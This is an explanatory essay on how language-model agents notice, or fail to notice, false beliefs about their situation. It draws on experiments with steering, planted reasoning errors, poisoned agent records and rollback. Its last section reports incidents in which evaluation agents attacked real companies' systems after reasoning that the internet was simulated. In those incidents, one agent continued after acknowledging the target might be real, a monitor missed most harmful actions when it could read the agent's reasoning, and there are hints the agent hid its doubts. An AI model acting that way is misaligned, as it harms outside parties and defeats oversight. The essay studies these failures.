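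Reading its own text did not fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic. After a restart, its answers scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead supplied an equally long on-topic opening, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. Something about the model's own correction helped, but McKenzie and colleagues could not determine what.

Training can make a model notice steering without helping it resist the steering. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, with no false alarms. Five of the models then answered factual questions while the researchers steered them towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often than before the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

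Part of this increase is misleading, because strong steering often made the untrained models produce gibberish, which didn't count as the wrong answer. But the trained models did not use what they had detected. Rivera and Africa think the signal affects the model's report but not the computation that produces its answer. In a similar experiment, McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction. It restarted its answers more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve them.

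### Wrong turns in the written reasoning

A mistake in the written reasoning should be easier to catch, because the model can read it. Many reflection methods take this for granted. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) points out that Reflexion and Self-Refine both assume the problem has already been identified.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested noticing and recovery separately. They used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions in maths, science and programming. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought:

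- rambling with no useful content
- reasoning about a completely different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question.

The researchers first showed a model the question and the thought, and asked whether the thought was helpful. They then inserted the same thought at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

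When asked, the larger models recognised thoughts about a different question almost perfectly. All the models were poor at recognising wrong solutions, and did worse at this than at solving the problems. But even the thoughts that were easy to recognise greatly reduced accuracy once they were part of the model's own reasoning, by 92% in the worst case.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the largest model had been given the start of a thought about a different question. In 28 of them, it continued with the wrong question. In 29, it paused at least once to reconsider, but it checked only the steps in its current reasoning, never whether it was answering the right question. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it double-checked its commands on what it thought was a test server but never checked what the server was.

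The false belief here was arguably about the model's own situation, because it concerned what the model had been asked to do. In one of the successes, the model reread the question, saw that it was about number theory and not geometry, and concluded, "I must have misread it." It hadn't, because the experimenters had inserted the geometry. So the model corrected its belief about the task but formed a new false belief about its own past.

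Yang and colleagues found that adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought helped most with wrong solutions and with full-length thoughts about an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Their models did worse than those tested by Silver and colleagues, which often corrected errors inserted into their reasoning. Yang and colleagues often inserted a whole wrong line of thought, which may be harder to abandon than a single wrong step.

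*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning, the model often still reaches the right answer without visibly correcting the mistake. In those cases, the written reasoning is a poor guide to whether the model has dropped the false belief.

Conversely, an error can leave clear traces in the activations and still end up in the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes five models whose context the researchers had secretly corrupted. Probes distinguished corrupted cases from clean ones with scores above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the strength of the signal did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. When the models reasoned in writing, their accuracy on the corrupted cases fell to 1.2%.

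*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for mistakes that models made themselves. A probe predicted from the models' activations, with a score of 0.95, whether a piece of reasoning was correct. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong, compared with 4.87 when they were right. The researchers could not use the signal to repair the reasoning, and concluded that it reflects how well the computation is going but does not control it. The word "awareness" in the title may therefore be too strong for this signal.

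### Noticing, recovery and model size

| Where the error was | What the experimenters planted | How often models noticed | How often they recovered | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Ordinary facts | Rarely, except for absurd facts | Rarely, even after long reasoning | Larger models believed the facts as firmly or more firmly |
| Activations | An unrelated concept, or a false trace of an intention | About 20% of trials for Claude Opus 4.1, when told what to look for | 3.8% of trials for Llama-3.3-70B, or 14.8% with a reminder | Larger models often did better, but not consistently |
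| Written reasoning | Wrong solutions, or work on another question | Almost always for work on another question, when asked; much less often for wrong solutions | Often not, with accuracy falling by up to 92% | Larger models noticed more, but did worse after short irrelevant thoughts |

The rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ. But the models that noticed most often were answering a direct question about whether something was wrong. To recover on its own, an agent has to raise that question during other work and then act on the answer. Larger models were not reliably better at recovering. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, because the larger models were more inclined to continue a thought that appeared to be their own.

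Nearly all the planted beliefs that count as situational were about the model's own processing, its last word or its current task. None of these experiments gave a model a false belief about the date, or about whether its surroundings were real, and then let it investigate. Slocum and colleagues also tested models that came across contradictory evidence, but that evidence was about ordinary facts. The steered models could read only their own text. An agent with a clock, a search tool or a folder to open might do better if it uses them and believes what it finds.

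## How an agent's own record keeps a mistake alive

When an agent opens a folder to check on a file, it reads the result alongside everything it has already written. If it once wrote "I saved the file", it will reread that sentence at every later step until something removes it. The sentence looks the same whether the agent wrote it after checking the folder or was guessing.

The agent may then repeat the claim in its plan, its list of goals and its next summary. All four entries come from one guess, so they aren't good evidence for the claim, as independent observations by four people would be. An agent that counts them as support makes the same mistake as Roxanne with her fuel gauge.

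A record full of mistakes can also lead an agent to make more, because a language model tends to imitate the text it is continuing.

### Gemini's search for the tea

In 2025, independent developer Joel Zhang had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. His software passed information from the game's memory to the model as text and turned the model's replies into button presses. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model summarised what it had done every 100 turns, and the software cleared the old actions from its context. Every 1,000 turns, the model compressed the summaries again. It also kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones.

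At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player has to bring him tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini became convinced several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The idea came from the model's training, but its notes helped sustain such ideas. Google calls it context poisoning when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and reports that this can take a very long time to undo. In one example, the model planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move. In another, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, losing half its money, to return to the nearest Pokémon Center instead of trying to walk out.

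Failure did not quickly correct the belief about the tea, probably because each failure was weak evidence. Even if the tea were in the game, most buildings would not contain it. Gemini did better when its failures were clearer. When it was stuck on a road it could not leave on foot, it tried one method after another for four hours and then thought of flying to another town.

Zhang's software also used another copy of Gemini as a critic. Every 25 turns, it read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations. But Google lists this critic as one source of the model's fixations. The critic had the same weights and read the same notes, so it was ill-suited to catching errors in either. For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several of the old mistakes, but Google thinks it may also have kept the model from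 using some helpful knowledge.

Long records caused trouble even without invented facts. Breunig's *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* quotes Google's finding that the agent tended to repeat old actions and made fewer new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google did not rerun the game with corrected notes, so the case does not show how much of the delay the notes caused.

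### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of past mistakes with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a whole number. On every turn they named one of these words, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

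If a model got each step right with the same probability *p* and never fixed a mistake, its chance of a perfect run would fall to one half after about

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. At 99% accuracy, that is 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15. Its accuracy was falling as it went along.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a longer context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Even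 models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a clean history, got worse after a faulty one.

Reasoning in writing did fix the problem, at least in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

But a model's accuracy can stay steady even if it never corrects its earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the record gives a total of 40 when the true total is 50, and the next number is 7. A model that answers 47 gets full credit. The score therefore measures only whether the model went on making new mistakes.

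Two other remedies had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total before each step, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because each step needs only the latest total. If that total is already wrong, though, the shortened record no longer contains the numbers needed to detect the error.

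Real agents may fail in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues read annotated recordings of failed runs and judged that self-conditioning, or something like it, played a part in roughly 20% of failures on general research tasks, 33% in a simulated shop and 48% in a simulated household. In one household run, the agent's early notes left out which objects it had already checked, and so did its later notes. The percentages depend on the researchers' judgment, and the similarity between earlier and later errors doesn't show that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

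### Wrong turns in conversation

Conversations are a more familiar example. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving school maths problems, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models performed on average 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once.

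The models often guessed missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it. For instance, a model asked how long someone needs to get ready for a snowball fight might assume a number of snowballs before the user has given one. Performance dropped mostly because of chance differences in how conversations began. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

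One comparison isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. It covers four of the six kinds of task:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, then all again in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the facts at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss. Even with the complete list, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when the same list was given at the start of a new conversation.

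The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. This seems to conflict with what Sinha and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. A model can add a number without looking at its old answers, whereas in a conversation it has to work out the task from a context that mixes the user's facts with its own guesses.

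Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. To find out what the model's own replies contribute, researchers have to change those replies while keeping the user's messages fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, by replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last reply again.

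Replacing the original replies raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of conversations, short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and replacements as long as the originals raised them by 0.068, so the gain did not come from shortening the context. Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of this may be luck, since each conversation had several chances to improve, but the harm seems to come from a few particular replies.

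*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a clearer effect on 48 tasks. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in 5 only with them. Mistral-7B, a small model, tended to keep asking for more information when its earlier replies were in view, even though it already had enough to answer.

Newer models have become better at keeping a correct answer over several turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) compares models' accuracy on medical questions when they see all the options together and when they see them one after another. Seeing the options one after another lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by only 2.3. But GPT-5.2 was much worse at maintaining a decision not to answer than at keeping a correct answer. When it had declined to answer and then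 had to defend that decision, the share of cases in which it declined fell by 29.5 points.

Letting a model look things up does not remove the problem either. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models that could retrieve documents still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, and the best retrieval method had the largest drop. This is partly because a search based on part of a question finds different documents.

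### Deleting the text

One way to stop a model's own words from misleading it is to delete them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of doing this on real conversations, using four models including GPT-5.2. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. When its earlier reply was left in the conversation, the model carried over a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

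Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. A complete reset, which also deleted the user's messages, made the answers considerably worse. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers, and most of the earlier replies came from old chat logs rather than from the models being tested.

Deleting earlier attempts from the record also helps a model's next step more than its final result. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) examines models that get stuck in a loop while repeatedly revising a draft. Removing the earlier drafts and feedback made a Llama model 42.2 percentage points more likely to break out of the loop at the next step, and a GLM model 49.2 points more likely. But it improved final success much less reliably, and on some other tasks it made the models more likely to stay stuck.

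### Cleaning the record while the world stays wrong

In these tests, the mistake existed only in the text. An agent's mistake may also have changed a database or a booking, and deleting the text does not undo that change. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents mid-task and saved both the record and the exact state of the simulated world, so that they could change one without changing the other and have a model continue from there.

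In their first experiment, agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. Pakhomov and colleagues chose 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value. They prepared four versions of the record, while the wrong value stayed in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each version. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares (usually three) that held the right value at the end:

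| What the model read | Score |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the error | 50.1% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The original record and a note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| A rewritten record, in which the agent appeared to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note added 15.2 percentage points compared with the empty note, while the rewritten record subtracted 6.4 points compared with the original. The two effects differ by 21.6 points (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 25.1).

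Both the note and the rewritten record contained the correct value, so the rewritten record should have helped if the models were just copying values they could see. A model may instead use its record to work out what remains to be done, and not go back to a square that seems finished. This fits part of the result, but the rewriting did more harm in total to the other squares than to the rewritten one, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that.

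The gain from the note is weaker evidence of unaided recovery than it appears, because someone who already knew the answer had to write the note, making it an attempted outside reset. About three quarters of the gain came from the square that the note named. In separate runs, a note with only the correct value produced most of the improvement, while the results were too uncertain to show whether a note that identified the error without giving the answer helped. An agent that only suspects a mistake is closer to the second case.

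The note also appeared as a message from the user, and Tsui found that some models correct errors more readily when the errors seem to come from someone else. So the comparison does not show that truth alone caused the difference. Many runs also reached their 24-step limit, though the gap between the two effects was already there after six steps.

### False receipts

The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had first changed some data, for example by sending an email. They then varied two things independently. One was the receipt, the app's reply to the agent's action, which reported either success or failure. The other was whether the change was really in the database. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the whole task in the following shares of 1,040 runs:

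| | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| The change is there | 48.8% | 38.5% |

When the receipt was true, the models did about equally well whether the step had worked or failed. A false success receipt lowered their success rate by 16.9 points, and a false failure receipt lowered it by 10.4. The effect of getting a success receipt instead of a failure receipt therefore differed by 27.3 points depending on whether the step had actually worked. This difference was clearly positive in six of the eight models tested, which came from four companies, and positive by a looser standard in a seventh. The eighth, GPT-4o-mini, repeated the step more than half the time regardless of what the receipt and the database contained.

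After a false success receipt, the models sent the same request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the requested change had really been made. So they often responded to the actual state of the world, which they presumably came across while working, rather than blindly trusting the receipt. But they sometimes failed the task even after noticing that a step was missing.

A false failure receipt leads to the opposite mistake, in which the agent does the job twice. In tasks where the step had added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt and in 4% after a true success receipt. The failure receipt may have been more persuasive because it stated outright that no data had changed, while the success receipts were often less explicit. Pakhomov and colleagues asked a similar question on the grid tasks and found a much smaller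 difference of 3.9 points.

Pakhomov and colleagues created these false receipts, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur. In the 75 AppWorld runs they started from, all 72 successful changes were really in the database. A more common problem appeared in the grid tasks. Agents declared 1,074 of those runs finished, but in 393 of them, more than a third, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. These receipts were accurate, but they confirmed only that the agent had entered the value, not that the value was right.

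### Restoring the world and keeping the lesson

If cleaning the record leaves the world wrong, a developer can restore both. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe a system that does this without throwing away what the agent learned:

1. Before each action, the software saves the state of the environment and the agent's context.
2. Every few steps, or when the agent asks for help, a reviewer checks whether the current attempt is still promising. The reviewer is the same language model with different instructions.
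3. If it isn't, the model looks for the latest saved state from which the obstacle is gone, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.
4. The model writes down what the failed attempt revealed about the environment, what it achieved and why it failed.
5. The software restores the saved state and gives the agent these notes.

The hard part is deciding what may go into the notes. Suppose an agent found a key in a drawer, picked it up and then got stuck. After a rollback to a moment before it opened the drawer, "the key was in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is false. The system therefore leaves the agent's current situation out of its notes and treats observations that depended on cancelled actions as history to check again. Truth maintenance systems similarly withdraw conclusions that have lost their support, but here a language model has to judge which conclusions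 have lost it.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately on simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery system | 67.9% |
| Notes without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback without notes | 69.4% |
| Rollback with notes | 76.8% |

The notes and the rollback each added less than three percentage points alone, but together they added almost nine. An agent with only the rollback can make the same mistake again from the restored state, while an agent with only the notes knows about its mistake but has to work in a world that the mistake has already changed.

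Across three sets of tasks, the full system had the highest average success rate with each of three models, by 3 to 7 points over the next best method. But Reflexion, which keeps written lessons, did slightly better on general research tasks with the newest model. Rolling back more often didn't help. An older method rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for the new system, and completed only 53.5% of those tasks with DeepSeek-V3, fewer than an agent with no recovery system.

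The agent can ask for this kind of correction, but the reviewer decides whether to roll back and how far. The rollback is therefore an outside reset, even though the same model runs both the agent and the reviewer. Scheduled reviews also caught some failures that the agent had missed or reported too late. When only the agent could call for a review, the system completed 73.4% of the science tasks, fewer than when reviews were also scheduled.

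### Reset or repair

The methods differ in what they do to the pull of the old error, to the evidence that something went wrong, and to the world:

| Method | Pull of the error | Evidence of the error | Altered world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the error from the record | gone | lost | still wrong |
| Rewrite the error as a success | replaced by a new false belief | lost | still wrong |
| Keep the error and add a correction | weaker, but still there | kept | still wrong, but the agent can repair it |
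| Restore an earlier record and world | gone | lost | restored |
| Restore both and keep the lessons | mostly gone | kept in the notes | restored |

When a mistake has affected only the text, it is probably best to start again with all the facts stated. GPT-4o did much better that way than when it received the same facts at the end of a muddled conversation. Deleting the record is riskier once the agent has acted on its mistake. If the agent entered a wrong value, for example, a fresh copy would not believe that the entry was right, but it might not know that there was an error to look for.

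Losing the evidence of a mistake can also make an agent repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues cite an experiment by Esmail Gumaan on very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Deleting a failed step and trying again from a clean context made these models repeat the failed command more often than any other treatment did, and didn't raise their success rate. A clean context also doesn't protect against a mistake that comes from the weights, such as Gemini's idea of the tea.

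A rollback avoids many of these problems, but only where someone can restore the environment to an earlier state, as in a simulated household or a workspace of files. An agent that has already emailed a customer has to correct the mistake with a second email, and it needs a record of the first email to write the correction.

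## Agents told they were in a simulation while connected to the real internet

A developer can reset a simulated household after an agent makes a mistake, but can't reset the real internet. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems whose owners weren't involved in the exercise, and in some cases took or changed real data.

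Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three of these incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reinterpreted those three and added a fourth from January. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find information hidden on a practice network. The models were told that there was no internet access, but not which systems they could attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

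The agents had a good reason for their false belief at first. Their instructions supported it, and practice networks often contain realistic details. The three models that Anthropic studied closely differed in what they did as evidence against it accumulated:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did about signs of a mistake | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | Never checked whether it had permission | It lost access to the company's system |
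| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it can reach is simulated | Suspected the truth, then argued itself out of it | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Everything is a sealed copy of the internet | Ran tests and misread the results | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### A real company that seemed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run on the practice target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its written reasoning, the model called the company's website real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names were so similar and it could reach the site from the practice network. The model made this mistake in four runs and never stopped because of it.

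Anthropic paused the recording of one run at many points and asked the model about its situation. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. An agent in this position can avoid harm without correcting its false belief, because an estimated one in four chance that it is attacking an outsider is reason enough to stop and check.

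When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, the model acknowledged every time that no one had, so it could apparently work out the answer when prompted. In reruns without that question, its reasoning brought up ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old, as further evidence that the company was real, but the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system only fell from 69% to 67%. The model already thought the company was real, so the record did not address its actual mistake. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

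### Suspecting the truth and arguing back

Mythos 5 was right that its practice network was simulated, but it carried this belief over to the real internet. Early on, it noted that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet were real, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, it decided this because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for its secure connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. Gemini 3 made much the same mistake when it treated an unexpected date as a sign of fakery.

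After that, Mythos 5 interpreted what it saw as part of the simulation. When it found many real web domains, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When strangers' automated systems reacted to its actions, it assumed they were scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether any of this was real.

The internal research model did run tests after it reached the public internet while looking for its practice target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether this internet was real. Some evidence suggested that it was, such as genuine security certificates, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica and attacked systems that it took for other competitors' practice targets. About 600 actions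 later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

### The same evidence, read alone and in context

When fresh copies of Mythos 5 read each of the original agent's tool results on its own, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. According to Anthropic, the original agent had judged about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not raised the question for the other 27%.

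The copies had an easier task, because Anthropic asked them directly and showed them nothing that ruled out internet access. An agent with the original instructions could reasonably attribute a few realistic results to a good simulation, but Mythos 5 kept doing so for most of the run.

The comparison is fairer for the internal model because it covers a period when the model was itself considering whether the internet was real. The model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Separate copies counted 66% as signs of a real system. The gap is in the same direction as for Mythos 5 but less than half as large. The original mistake was not a fluke, since the model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation.

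Anthropic then pointed out to the internal model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of a real system, and asked whether this was biased. The model agreed at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it also changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. Anthropic had found the flaw in the model's reasoning, but the model still had to work out what followed from it.

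An agent's reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic had another model review the transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. The same reviewer caught the internal model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results.

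### How the admissions faded and came back

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Its answers changed greatly over the 1,881 actions of the run:

| Part of the run | Answers admitting possible real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Soon after it settled on the harmful plan (about action 70) | up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | around 60% |
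| Action 250 | about 15% |
| From there to the first compaction (about action 870) | roughly 5–25% |
| Between the first and second compactions | near zero |
| Just after the second compaction (about action 1,690) | about 40%, later about 30% |

So the model was most likely to acknowledge possible harm around when it chose the plan. New evidence is unlikely to explain the later decline, since most of the tool results looked real to fresh copies of the model. A more plausible cause is the growing amount of text in which the model had called its surroundings simulated or acted as if they were.

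The jump in admissions after the second compaction fits this explanation, because most of that text was gone. But the first compaction reduced admissions to almost nothing. The effect presumably depends on whether the summary keeps the early doubts.

The higher rate of admissions did not lead to a recovery either. Mythos 5 continued with a second version of its plan until the session timed out.

Asking the model to explain itself didn't help much either. When the model admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After the follow-up question, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% instead of changing its plan, although it had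 no new evidence.

### What stopped Mythos 5 and what did not

In another experiment, Anthropic edited what Mythos 5 had just read and reran the model from that point. When Anthropic added signs of a real system just as the model was about to commit to the harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the practice network in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as without the added signs. In one rerun, it noted that the target might be real and wrote "proceeding regardless".

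Believing that the target *might* be real was therefore not enough to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic also found five places in the original run where the model saw signs that the system was real and noted that its next step would work either way. None of these remarks came while it was considering a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care whether the system was real.

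A plain statement worked better. When Anthropic added one line saying that the host was on the public internet and not an emulated service, the model gave up its original route in every rerun, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. The internal model behaved similarly when Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence, never attacking the real systems but always looking for simulated ones. Both models seemed to revise their beliefs as little as possible, accepting that these particular systems were real but still assuming that a legitimate target existed somewhere.

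Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. With no reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

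The drop may partly reflect how the test worked. If the turns after the reminder came from the model's continued activity, its context included an example of it reading the instruction and carrying on anyway. That example may have been bad to follow, and it also hinted that the instruction didn't apply to what the model was doing. Either way, a single correction can stop influencing an agent within a few steps if the agent doesn't act on it immediately. That is a problem for an agent that corrects itself, since a doubt in its own notes is likely to carry less authority than a message from a user.

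### A recovery that rarely happened again

In its own run, the internal research model came closest to recovering. After recognising a real name, it gave up the belief that the company's system was part of a simulation and stopped the attack it had built on that belief, without anyone telling it the truth. The recovery was incomplete, because stopping did not undo what it had already done. When Anthropic asked about its targets at later points, the model at first always said they were real, but at a few points near the end it said so only about 10–30% of the time.

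Anthropic then reran the model from the moment of recognition, for up to ten actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. Further edits changed the rate:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's name and other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Its reasoning made to begin with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning made to begin by saying that the setting was simulated | 0% |
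| Its reasoning made to begin by saying that the setting was real | 100% |

Replacing the real name with a fictitious one can help distinguish a recovery from drift. The model stopped in 5.5% of replays with the evidence and in none without it, which suggests that the evidence caused the original correction. But in the rest of the replays with the same evidence, the model carried on. It seems fair to call the original episode a recovery, but not to conclude from it that the model can be relied on to recover.

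When the model's reasoning began from the truth, it acted accordingly in 100% of replays, so its failures came mostly from not drawing the right conclusion from what it saw. The researchers supplied that conclusion, so these replays were outside resets and don't count as further recoveries. The neutral opening also more than doubled the rate, so rewriting the start of the reasoning may have some effect of its own.

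The model could be unlikely to stop at any one moment but still likely to stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same context kept leading it to the same conclusion, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, though the momentum effect gives some reason to expect that the model would keep reaching the same conclusion.

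The models may also have held on to the false belief because they had no other way to finish. In a further test, Anthropic gave the internal model a command for ending the task if a fault had made it impossible, and said there would be no penalty for using it. The model used the command within four turns every time from the point where its practice target disappeared, but within ten turns only 40% of the time from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real.

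The fourth incident supports this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it. Another configuration error blocked the command, and the model tried seven more times during the run. It then attacked outside systems, which it described as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps but never called simulated. An agent that can end its task has less need for a belief that justifies continuing.

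### Was the belief sincere?

If Mythos 5 knew all along that the internet was real but wrote that it wasn't, it had no false belief to correct, and better evidence would not have helped.

In its first account, in July, Anthropic accepted what the models said they believed. It wrote that they had "arguably reasonably" believed the systems to be simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It also noted that the newest model had stopped by itself, and thought that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately, though the replays later made this seem less likely.

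In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about the models' beliefs and described their reasoning as biased towards whatever would let them continue, and their behaviour as reckless. It did not accuse Mythos 5 of lying, because it found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. Anthropic's account roughly matches motivated reasoning in people, where someone who wants an outcome can overlook evidence against it without deciding to deceive anyone.

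Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 may have been hiding its doubts from people. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. But promising secrecy also suggests to the model that there is something to confess, which could by itself produce more confessions. Anthropic argues that the model's answers cannot all have been honest reports of its beliefs, since some contradicted one another. That argument holds only if the belief stayed the same between answers, and a model's beliefs can change as it reasons.

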